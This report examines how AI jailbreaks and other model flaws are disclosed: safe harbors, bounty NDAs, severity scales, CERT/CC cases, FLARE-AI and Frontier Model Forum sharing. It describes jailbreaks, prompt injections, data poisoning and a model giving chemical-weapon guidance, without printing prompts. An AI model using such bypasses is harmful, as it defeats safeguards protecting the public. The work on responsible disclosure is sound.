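The paper also draws on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues about how the rules affected their work. Some researchers might choose mild prompt attacks over dangerous ones, or text over images, to avoid trouble. Others showed their results only to close contacts because nobody had told them what they could publish. Much of the work focused on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama 2, which people can download and test on their own computers without risking an account ban. As the paper acknowledges, these discussions leave out everyone who was too worried to start, so they may understate the problem. They may also overstate it, because the participants were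 campaigning to change the rules.

They wanted companies to make two commitments. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue anyone who followed its disclosure rules. It would treat their research as authorized under the computer-access law, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbade the testing. Under the technical safe harbor, it would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize researchers' accounts, hear appeals openly, and restore any account suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

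Someone planning an attack might claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues argue convincingly that, for lawsuits, nobody needs to decide in advance who is honest, because a court can look at what the person did. Someone who sold a jailbreak and never reported it would have no protection.

This answer works less well for account suspensions. A company that sees a user extracting instructions for growing a pathogen has to decide quickly whether to suspend the account, perhaps before any report arrives. The paper therefore suggests that universities and non-profits vet researchers beforehand and take responsibility for any misuse by the people they approve. If companies won't share the power to approve researchers, they could at least offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Vetting would probably help a graduate student at a well-known university more than an unknown hobbyist.

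The researchers published an open letter alongside the paper, asking companies for both protections. Three of them, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), then argued to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discourage safety research by "implicitly threatening to ban" people who demonstrate flaws. Almost a year after the review, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protections for outside evaluation.

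### The request for a copyright exemption

A change in the law would protect researchers regardless of what the companies promised. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions from Section 1201 every three years, and security researchers had already won one. In the round that ended in October 2024, AI researchers petitioned for an exemption to cover testing whether AI systems are trustworthy. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote letters calling for legal protection for such research. The Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Copyright Office, rejected the petition.

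The Center for Cybersecurity Policy still considers the reasoning good news for researchers. The Copyright Office refused partly because it thought Section 1201 doesn't apply to much of what they do. In its view, three common techniques don't violate the section on their own: using jailbreak prompts or prompt injections, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how quickly a user can send requests. If a company threatens to sue under Section 1201 over a jailbreak prompt, the researcher can now quote the Copyright Office in reply.

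But this is an interpretation of one section of one law. Someone who breaks encryption to study a model's bias probably still violates Section 1201, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a separate legal risk. The interpretation also doesn't change any company's terms of service, so a researcher who opens a second account after a ban may not violate Section 1201 but could still lose that account. The next round of exemptions to Section 1201 is due in 2027.

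### What the developers promise now

OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic in protecting research on model behavior. In its July 2024 bounty rules, OpenAI refused to pay for jailbreaks but promised a safe harbor for "model issues research" that followed the policy. The rules also took precedence over any conflicting agreement, which should include terms of service that forbid the same research. The protection is still somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI also told researchers to test only systems in scope and described the content of a model's answers as "strictly out of scope". OpenAI's general disclosure page doesn't resolve this, since it contains no safe harbor and refers readers to the bounty rules.

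Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) promises not to take legal action over good-faith security research, but excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". The May 2026 policy for its security bounty drops that phrase but puts jailbreaks out of scope. It invites people to email jailbreaks to the company, but doesn't make clear whether the safe harbor covers the testing needed to find them. A researcher who sends one may be giving Anthropic evidence that they broke its terms.

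Both Anthropic policies still leave the question of good faith to the company's "sole determination", the kind of wording that Longpre and colleagues criticized in 2024. Both also require researchers to comply with all applicable laws, which could undermine the promise of safe harbor. Researchers want that protection because it is unclear whether a jailbreak violates the computer-access law, and neither policy explicitly declares the testing authorized.

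Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that safe harbors may not clearly apply where a disclosure program excludes jailbreaks, as SpaceXAI's, Google's and Meta's do. IBM, another signatory, has a separate safe harbor policy, but it defines good-faith research as testing for a security flaw or vulnerability (IBM, 2025). A researcher studying whether an IBM model gives biased answers would have trouble relying on that policy.

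HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounties, has written standard terms that would close much of this gap. Its older safe harbor, from 2022, covers conventional security research, and new programs get it by default. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) added one for AI research, which each company has to switch on. It covers people who probe a model's behavior, look for unintended outputs or try to bypass its safeguards. A company that adopts it agrees to:

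- treat good-faith AI research as authorized and take no legal action over it;
- give researchers limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service;
- support them if somebody else brings a claim over the authorized research.

These terms apply only to AI systems that the company owns or controls, and they don't widen the scope of its bounty, so a company could protect people who look for jailbreaks without paying them. HackerOne also advises companies not to decide alone whether someone acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, it says, they should refer to established best practices, and the company shouldn't withdraw protection retroactively. Anthropic's "sole determination" wording seems to conflict with that advice.

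The leading developers show little sign of having adopted the AI terms. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when CyberScoop asked them for comment at the launch. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's security bounty from May 2026 leaves the safe harbor settings for both AI and conventional research blank. The older disclosure program that Anthropic (2026) closed that month had the conventional safe harbor switched on but the AI setting blank. A blank setting gives researchers nothing to rely on, although it is not a refusal.

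Even HackerOne's AI terms mainly offer researchers legal protection. The limited exemption from a company's terms of service might discourage the company from banning a researcher, but HackerOne's description includes no promise to keep researchers' accounts open or restore them.

The closest thing to a technical safe harbor is special access for people the company has vetted. Anthropic's biology bounty, for example, includes free model access. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program loosens the blocks on security work for approved users, and independent researchers can apply for its Defense Access tier. OpenAI began a similar pilot for cybersecurity, acknowledging that restrictions meant to prevent harm have "historically created friction for good-faith work".

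These cybersecurity schemes mostly help people who use a model to find holes in other software. They don't give general permission to test the model itself, and Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full to approved users. The company also chooses who gets in. Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improved their chances of joining its access programs, and said that people without connections might never hear back.

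### What the NDAs cover

A researcher who has permission to test may still need permission to publish. The rules differ between channels, even within the same company.

| Channel | NDA required | May the researcher tell other affected developers? | When may the researcher publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Yes | No clear permission | No stated date |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent, on a plain reading | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
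| Anthropic cyber jailbreak channel | No | Yes | After agreeing on the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic security bounty | None stated | Yes | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| OpenAI security bounty, 2024 rules | None stated | No clear permission | After OpenAI's authorization, which it aims to give within 90 days |

When OpenAI opened its first biology contest in July 2025, it put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). It used the same wording for its April 2026 contest, and the ongoing program that replaced that contest in July also requires an NDA. Read literally, "findings" includes even a statement that a jailbreak exists.

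Anthropic lets participants reveal that its biology program exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to disclose almost anything else, including the test questions, how the filters work and who the other participants are. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share or publish whatever they submit.

Anthropic's cyber channel shows that the company can work without these restrictions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave doubt that the severity of the risk explains the difference. They attribute it to outside pressure, because after the suspension of Fable 5 the company badly needed to show that it handled jailbreaks credibly. The timing supports their explanation. A more charitable explanation is that security researchers have decades of experience with coordinated disclosure, while nobody has an equally well-tested routine for publishing ways to extract information about pathogens.

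### Is the secrecy justified?

The case for secrecy is strong while a jailbreak still works. Publishing the prompt gives every reader the same access, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that criminals or terrorists could use it to collect dangerous information before the company can respond. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak AI models. Anthropic's proposed severity scale for cyber jailbreaks reflects the same concern. It gives the maximum discoverability score to a technique that is already public, and zero to one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential.

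Some details may also be worth keeping secret after a fix. A company may have blocked one prompt but not similar ones, and a competitor's model may still be vulnerable to the original. The biology bounties also use a fixed set of harmful questions, which would be less useful as a test if it were public.

None of this justifies an indefinite ban on discussing a jailbreak that no longer works anywhere. Researchers could say that they had beaten a model's biology filter, how long the company took to respond and whether the fix held, without revealing the prompt. This would teach policymakers and customers something important about the safeguards without teaching anyone how to make a weapon. Planned publication also puts pressure on a company to fix the flaw, and an NDA with no end date removes that pressure.

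Strict NDAs may also drive away the people the bounties are meant to attract. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote someone with relevant interests who thought signing an NDA for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology contest was "a lot to ask", and they report that many jailbreakers publish on the social network X instead. This evidence is anecdotal, and neither company has published figures on how many people refuse to sign. But if even a few skilled people post working jailbreaks because they dislike the NDA, it will have caused the kind of leak it was meant to prevent.

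Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement. Researchers would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the flaw or a reasonable period had passed. They could also notify governments and any other developer whose models were affected.

### One jailbreak, three companies

A researcher who finds a universal biology jailbreak that works on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google must have tested all three, so they have probably broken at least one company's terms before reporting anything.

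A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models could earn $50,000 by reporting it to OpenAI's bounty program. They would also be under an NDA that covers their findings and has no published exception for other developers, so telling Anthropic or Google might breach it. Joining Anthropic's bounty program as well wouldn't clearly help, because each company would have its own NDA and neither could release the researcher from the other's. Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that its in-product feedback forms had no place to describe a method. Google's model could remain vulnerable while the researcher is afraid to report the jailbreak.

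The researcher could try to warn everyone before signing anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report such a jailbreak directly, but they can use Anthropic's public form, which offers no reward. The Anthropic page that introduces the form doesn't mention an NDA, a safe harbor or permission to publish. A researcher who wants both to be paid and to warn all three companies would need to get the exceptions in writing before joining a bounty.

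Telling a government about a flaw raises the same difficulty, because neither company's published bounty terms make an exception for officials. A researcher who thought a company was ignoring a dangerous flaw would need legal advice before contacting the authorities.

If the jailbreak unlocks help with cyberattacks and one of the three models is Fable 5, the researcher can report it through Anthropic's cyber channel, tell OpenAI and Google the same day, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The researcher earns nothing, but no contract with Anthropic prevents them from warning the other companies. The prompt can stay secret while the companies work on it, so the channel provides the protection that the NDAs are supposed to.

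If the same prompt works against three companies' models, Anthropic might fix its model in a week and agree to publication while Google's remained vulnerable for another two months. Publishing the full prompt then would expose Google's model, so the researcher should wait for all three companies or leave the prompt out. But without a deadline, the slowest company could keep the finding secret indefinitely. The 90 days that Longpre and colleagues suggest would be a reasonable limit for withholding a general description. If Google still had no fix by then, the researcher could disclose that the flaw existed but still withhold the prompt.

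## What happens to a report after it is sent?

Researchers who report a jailbreak can't count on the tracking number, severity score, repair and eventual public notice that they could usually expect after reporting an ordinary security hole. Some jailbreak reports have led to repairs within weeks, others to an argument about how serious the flaw was, or to nothing beyond an automated email. Apart from an outside test of reporting channels in February 2024, the evidence is mostly individual cases, so it shows what can happen better than it shows how often.

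In software security, researchers can turn to an outside coordinator when a vendor is slow or a flaw affects several vendors. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done this work since 1988. It takes reports about any vendor's products, helps arrange fixes and publishes an advisory after an agreed embargo, so a vendor can't keep a flaw secret by ignoring the report. CERT/CC also handles reports of jailbreaks, but few AI researchers seem to know that.

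### Finding the right form

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. They also consulted 49 people from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They found five problems:

- Reporting channels are hard to find, and it is unclear what happens after submission.
- It is also unclear which flaws each channel accepts, and each sorts them into different categories.
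- Many forms leave out details that engineers need.
- Recipients rarely coordinate with other affected companies.
- Reporters get little guidance about evidence that is illegal to possess.

Many of the AI researchers interviewed didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or couldn't tell which one applied to the flaw they had found. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of reports. OpenAI had one form for harmful content and another for security flaws, and some problems could fit either.

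| Form | Accepts | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Total fields | Process for sharing reports with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty | Vulnerabilities | No | 8–9 | 10–12 | Yes |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents | No | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | 4 | 7 | Yes |
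| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | Yes | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI | Incidents in any system | No | 15 | 53 | Yes |

The researchers examined these forms between July 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since opened new channels, so people who find a flaw have more places to report it, but choosing between them is no easier.

A short form encourages people to report, but it may not give an engineer enough to work with. Claude comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, through other companies' products or from their own code. A jailbreak that works in one of these settings may fail in another. Developers told the researchers they need to know the model, the version, how the reporter accessed it and where the reporter was. Most forms either have a field for only the model's name or leave the other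 details to an open text box.

Only the CERT/CC and Google forms have a field for whether the flaw is already public or soon will be. Its omission from the other forms is strange, because a company should respond faster to a jailbreak that is already circulating on social media.

Guidance on handling illegal evidence matters most for image generators. Someone who finds that a model produces child sexual abuse material may commit a crime by saving an image and attaching it to the report. Of the 12 reporting systems, only the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, included such guidance in its submission form, although Google sends such reports to a separate legal channel.

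### Getting an answer

Anyone who completes CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* gets an email with a tracking number. Reporters who open an account can check the status of their case and may help coordinate the response. They can use a pseudonym, and CERT/CC credits them in anything it publishes unless they object.

In an August 2026 essay, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a very different experience with AI developers. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address for reporting model flaws. He included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. When the essay came out, he had received only an automated reply.

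The two also tried the feedback tools inside Google's products, which Google recommends in place of a jailbreak bounty. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe" or say that the AI "Took a harmful action". Google didn't acknowledge the feedback or provide a way to track it. A second form, for illegal content, carried a warning that submitting it "does not guarantee that any action will be taken".

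Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, has better access because it tests unreleased models for several developers, but it still found the experience uneven. Developers listened, but they disputed the severity of its findings, decided on their own when to update their safeguards and gave no guarantee that they would act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to use personal contacts on the relevant teams, which most researchers lack, to get attention for a finding.

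This account comes from people with a stake in the outcome. They want an independent body to handle jailbreak reports, and FAR.AI works in the same field. The essay doesn't include SpaceXAI's side, and the company may have read the email and changed its model without replying. Still, Barton-Cooper used the address the company had told people to use, and ten months is a long time to leave a report about chemical weapons unanswered.

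Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of the silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company's records of its model's dangers could later help someone prove negligence. The motive is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no evidence that it explains any particular case. Silence also may not be the safer choice, because the email is already in the company's inbox and a jury might think worse of a company that ignored it.

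### How serious is it?

The Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. In December 2023, less than five months after OpenAI signed the White House commitments, it told OpenAI about a way around ChatGPT's restrictions on describing people in pictures. OpenAI replied the same day, saying its bounty did not cover this type of flaw. The Zero Day Initiative rated the flaw 6.5 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual severity scale for software flaws.

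CVSS was not designed for jailbreaks, and for years developers had no shared alternative. They graded reports by their own rules, which they often did not publish. This became a serious problem for Anthropic in 2026, when the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 over a reported cyber jailbreak. The company and the government had no agreed way to describe how dangerous the jailbreak was.

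In July Anthropic published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It worked on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Glasswing, its cybersecurity partnership, according to Quartz (2026). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes it as explicitly modeled on CVSS. Graders score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Output that speeds up an expert scores higher than output that only helps a beginner. The score falls if much of the output is wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the useful parts.
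- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique in the first place.

The sum determines one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. Graders can raise the final level but not lower it. They can raise it, for instance, if a fix is unlikely soon or if the model has revealed a dangerous new vulnerability in widely used software.

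Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a notorious security hole in logging software that many programs depend on. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it, Anthropic would have considered that a major gain for an attacker, according to SecurityBrief UK. No existing tool could have done this. Using a jailbreak to find the same hole today would score zero, because every security scanner already detects it and an attacker would gain nothing new.

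This is a sensible way to measure danger, but it means a score can go out of date in months as other models improve. A company reviewing old cases would need to know the date of each score as well as the score itself.

Under the discoverability criterion, a confidential jailbreak scores higher once somebody leaks it. That is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak needs attention first, but it would be a bad basis for rewards, because researchers could earn more by leaking their findings. Anthropic's cyber channel doesn't pay, so this problem hasn't arisen yet.

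### Should developers grade themselves?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but object to developers applying it to their own models. Companies like to announce that their safeguards have survived outside testing, so they have a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor.

A published scale makes it harder for a company to score a jailbreak too low, because a researcher can do the same calculation and challenge the result. But the rule against lowering a score helps only after someone has scored the jailbreak honestly. A company that wanted a low score could decide that existing tools already offered the same help, set the capability gain to zero and stop there. Comparing a model with existing tools takes judgment, so honest companies and researchers are also most likely to disagree at this step.

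Developers have some claim to grade reports, because they can see whether other users have tried the same technique and whether a second safeguard would have caught it. Researchers have reason to exaggerate severity, since a critical jailbreak brings more attention than a minor one. Independent graders aren't always harsher than developers. In 2025 CERT/CC described two jailbreaks that worked on most of the leading chatbots as "of low severity on their own".

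An appeals process seems better than taking grading away from developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent expert should hear disputes. If the company overrode the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. MITRE, a non-profit, already handles disputes over entries in the main public catalog of software vulnerabilities, and an independent panel settled disagreements in a 2024 trial of AI flaw reporting at the DEF CON hacker conference. The process would also be fairly cheap, because the expert would review only contested cases.

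The Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating system in November 2026. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). If the Forum's members adopt it, they will at least be able to compare each other's scores, although these members are the companies whose models are scored.

### Repair and publication

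Research cited by Longpre and colleagues found that software vendors release patches much faster when outsiders disclose flaws. FAR.AI's experience suggests that AI developers mostly set their own deadlines, and NDAs remove the pressure that planned publication would create.

Dave Kuszmar's report to OpenAI shows that a coordinator can make a difference. Kuszmar found a ChatGPT jailbreak in November 2024 and tried to contact the company. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd, even though its bounty rules there excluded jailbreaks. SC Media reports that he went to CERT/CC, a coordinator, after failing to reach OpenAI directly.

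CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December and also reproduced the jailbreak. It published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) on 30 January, 45 days after the notification. By then OpenAI had mitigated the flaw, and a spokesperson said, "We appreciate you for disclosing your findings." Journalists were also asking about the jailbreak, so CERT/CC may not deserve all the credit. But OpenAI, which had earlier sent Kuszmar to the wrong place, dealt with his finding in under seven weeks once a recognized body was involved.

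A repair is harder to verify in a chatbot than in ordinary software. When a company repairs a web browser, it releases a new numbered version, but it can change a chatbot without users seeing any difference. If a reporter's prompt stops working, the company may have fixed the underlying weakness, blocked that particular wording or changed the model for an unrelated reason. The reporter can try a few variations of the prompt, but can't see which change the company made.

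OpenAI also repairs flaws reported through its normal channels. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes reporting an apparent leak of other people's personal and health information from ChatGPT. OpenAI reopened the report, gave it the highest priority, paid $2,000 and fixed the flaw. Uzonyi attributes part of the early difficulty to a problem peculiar to AI, since a chatbot that prints what looks like a stranger's medical record may be leaking it or making it up. As of Uzonyi's latest correspondence, OpenAI had not approved publication of the full account because it was still analyzing the case after the repair. This is the reporter's account, and it concerns a data leak, which OpenAI's security bounty was designed to handle.

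Figures from Mindgard, an AI security company, also suggest that vendors respond better to reports of security holes than to reports of jailbreaks. Its *Disclosures* page lists 156 flaws that it has reported to 24 vendors since mid-2025. The vendors accepted 132 and have repaired 98. Many of the flaws are conventional holes in software for running AI models, such as those that let an attacker run their own code. Mindgard has a commercial interest in a high count. No comparable tally exists for jailbreaks, so nobody can compare the repair rates.

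Some testers have written their own rules for publication. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, distinguishes in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* between security vulnerabilities and other flaws in a model's behavior. It counts universal jailbreaks among the vulnerabilities and tells the developer about them before publishing. It wants to remain free to publish about most behavioral flaws, partly because public attention gives developers a reason to improve their models.

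### One flaw, several companies

Jailbreaks often work on several companies' models because the models have similar training data and designs, as Ruth Appel explains in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). Other companies build products on those models, and the products can inherit their weaknesses. A flaw in one model might therefore affect a rival's chatbot, a coding tool and a bank's customer service assistant.

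CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) gives an unusually clear example of jailbreaks that work across different developers' chatbots. Kuszmar found one and Jacob Liddle the other. With nearly identical wording, the first worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. The second worked on all of these except Meta AI.

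CERT/CC, the coordinator, did not warn all the companies at the same time. It contacted Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X, which it listed as the vendor of Grok, on 8 April. The first five companies had 50 days to prepare before CERT/CC published on 25 April, while X had 17.

CERT/CC wrote that various companies had responded and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but its page displays a statement only from DeepSeek. DeepSeek considered the report a "traditional jailbreak attack", not an architectural flaw, and promised to keep improving its safeguards. CERT/CC reported receiving no statement from the other six companies, so a customer reading the page could not tell whether Claude or Gemini was still vulnerable.

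Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people may notice a problem in one model without checking whether other vendors' products share it. Those who do check have to find and fill in each company's form separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that notifying a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

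The company that receives a report could pass it on to other developers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had some process for sharing reports with others, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers told competitors about flaws their models had in common. A company has little commercial reason to help a rival repair its model. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to exchange some such information, but a researcher can't see whether a particular warning has reached another company.

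AI companies and governments have paid more attention to coordination when AI finds flaws in other people's software. OpenAI's five-stage plan for such flaws lets the software's maintainers decide who learns of them first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). The US government has created a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to share and repair software flaws that AI discovers (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Neither the plan nor the clearinghouse was set up for flaws in the AI models themselves.

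### A standard report and a coordination center

In March 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 researchers, introduced the idea of a standard AI Flaw Report and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to everyone who needs it. The paper also recommended that companies protect good-faith researchers and pay for reports of a wider range of flaws.

The standard report covers what the flaw is, which system has it, when it occurred, how to reproduce it and which of the developer's policies it violates. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) adds that a report about a model's output should include how often the bad output appears. Knowing that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 40 of 100 attempts is more useful than having five screenshots of it doing so. Engineers can use the rate to tell whether a repair has reduced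 the problem, even if it hasn't eliminated it.

The center would send each report to the affected developers, to companies that host or use their models, and to government agencies where appropriate. It would set a date for publication and consider requests for more time. This would prevent the slowest company from keeping a finding secret, because the center would decide whether a delay was justified.

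Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal for an independent clearinghouse goes further. The clearinghouse would also grade jailbreaks, pay researchers from a fund supported by the developers, and publish how long each company takes to make repairs. The repair times would be especially valuable because no such figures exist yet. The funding is a weakness because the clearinghouse would depend on money from the companies it graded.

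Competing companies would have to trust either kind of center with information about their unfixed flaws. The center would also be a tempting target for attackers, who could steal working jailbreaks for many models in a single break-in.

### FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues have built part of this system. FLARE-AI, released on 1 July 2026, is a free website where anyone can prepare one report about any general-purpose AI system and send it to several organizations. By default it doesn't store the reports, which reduces the risk of theft.

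A reporter first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material. The other two answers determine which fields appear next. Only six fields are compulsory, but a reporter can complete up to 30, so a casual user can finish quickly and an expert can supply the details that developers want.

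The site then suggests recipients based on the model and the type of flaw, and the reporter chooses among them. The site produces a structured file that recipients' software can read, and can convert the report to the format that CERT/CC uses. A report for CERT/CC goes into VINCE, its case management system. Staff from CERT/CC and the Software Engineering Institute's AI security team review the report and contact the affected developers and other companies that use the models if they think contact is warranted. They can give the flaw a number in the public vulnerability catalog and publish a note about it, but they can't force anyone to repair it.

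FLARE-AI's paper says users can choose from dozens of recipients, including developers, government agencies and databases. Zhu and colleagues wrote that the site was still a demonstration at launch and delivered reports only to "a few organizations" that had agreed to receive them. They didn't say how many. For the other recipients, the site produced a list and a file to download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all advised on the design, but that doesn't mean their staff will read reports sent through the site.

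A change at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, may complicate how reports reach the government. CISA, which sponsors CERT/CC's site, announced a separate system, VINCE-NT, that all reports meant for the agency must go through after 17 November 2026. CERT/CC still accepts cases through the older VINCE. CISA therefore won't necessarily act on a report that a researcher sent to CERT/CC through FLARE-AI.

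The developers of FLARE-AI tested early versions with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had already found. The developers then fixed the confusing terms and missing options these sessions exposed. The sessions did not test whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, which the paper leaves to future work. For now, someone with an urgent jailbreak that affects Claude and Gemini would be wise to report it directly to Anthropic and Google as well as through FLARE-AI.

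## What do AI developers tell each other?

Six leading AI developers exchange jailbreaks, signs of attack and warnings about dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, under an agreement they announced in March 2025. The Forum says the exchange has made their models safer, but it has published neither the agreement nor any figures. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the members pass on most of what they find or very little.

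Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are the only signatories of the 2023 White House commitments that belong to the Forum. The other ten need some other way to keep the information-sharing pledge.

### Twenty months to an agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023 with a mandate to establish "trusted, secure mechanisms for sharing information" among companies, governments and others. This mandate was firmer than the pledge the four companies made to the White House that month, which referred only to a forum that "can facilitate" sharing.

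The members then took 20 months to sign an agreement. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published on 28 March 2025, the Forum had spent the past year working with the members' experts and lawyers to define what the companies would share and establish "necessary legal protections". That accounts for about 12 of the 20 months. The announcement does not explain the first eight, though the Forum was new and may have spent some of that time hiring.

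Antitrust law partly explains why AI developers are cautious about what they tell each other. Competitors may not coordinate on prices or divide up a market, and regulators can be suspicious when rivals exchange private information about their products. Suppose Google warned OpenAI that Google's next model had unexpectedly learned to write working malware. The warning would be useful for safety, but OpenAI would also learn how capable the model was and perhaps how close it was to release.

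The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements comply with antitrust law and protect members' intellectual property. But more than a year after the members signed, its executive director told a House subcommittee that companies still need guidance on which security information they may share under antitrust and export control law (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He gave no example of a lawyer stopping a warning, so it is hard to judge how much sharing the uncertainty prevents.

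### What members can share

The agreement covers three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum described in an issue brief in May 2026:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety or security. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted material in the data a model learns from. If Anthropic found a prompt that got past its biology filters, it could send the prompt to Google, whose engineers could try it on Gemini the same day.
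- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. Microsoft might notice hackers sending fake job offers to the engineers who look after its model files, and pass on the email addresses the hackers used.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with CBRN weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or operating autonomously. If OpenAI discovered in testing that a new model could break into a company's network unaided, it could warn the others that their next models might do the same.

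The Forum's channel closely matches two items in the heading of the second commitment, dangerous capabilities and attempts to circumvent safeguards. It leaves out much of the third, trust and safety risks in general. A company that found its chatbot encouraging teenagers to harm themselves would have no obvious reason to report it through this channel. The Forum chose the narrow scope deliberately, arguing that it brings together the teams who can solve the problem and spares them a large volume of marginal information.

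Capability warnings may be the most valuable of the three. A developer that receives one can revise its safety thresholds before its own model reaches the same level, as *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argued. These warnings are probably also the hardest to obtain, because the company giving one has to tell its rivals how capable its unreleased model is.

The agreement tries to reduce that risk by limiting what recipients can do with the information. They may use it to:

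- detect threats, monitor for misuse and prepare for incidents;
- test models, strengthen safeguards and find weaknesses in their own systems;
- conduct safety research, write internal safety policies and train models to be safer.

If Meta sent Amazon 500 jailbreak prompts, Amazon would be allowed to generate thousands of similar ones and train its model to refuse them all, but not to use the prompts in a sales presentation about the weaknesses of Meta's models. This restriction is easier to apply to a file of prompts than to news, because an executive who hears that a rival's next model is unusually good at hacking can't forget it when deciding when to release a competing product.

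### What the Forum has reported

The Frontier Model Forum first reported results on 16 February 2026, in a *Progress Update* stating that members had shared security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. The word "repositories" suggests that they exchange collections of prompts as well as individual warnings. Collections are useful for training a filter, but sharing them is little evidence of whether an urgent warning reaches the other five companies within hours or months.

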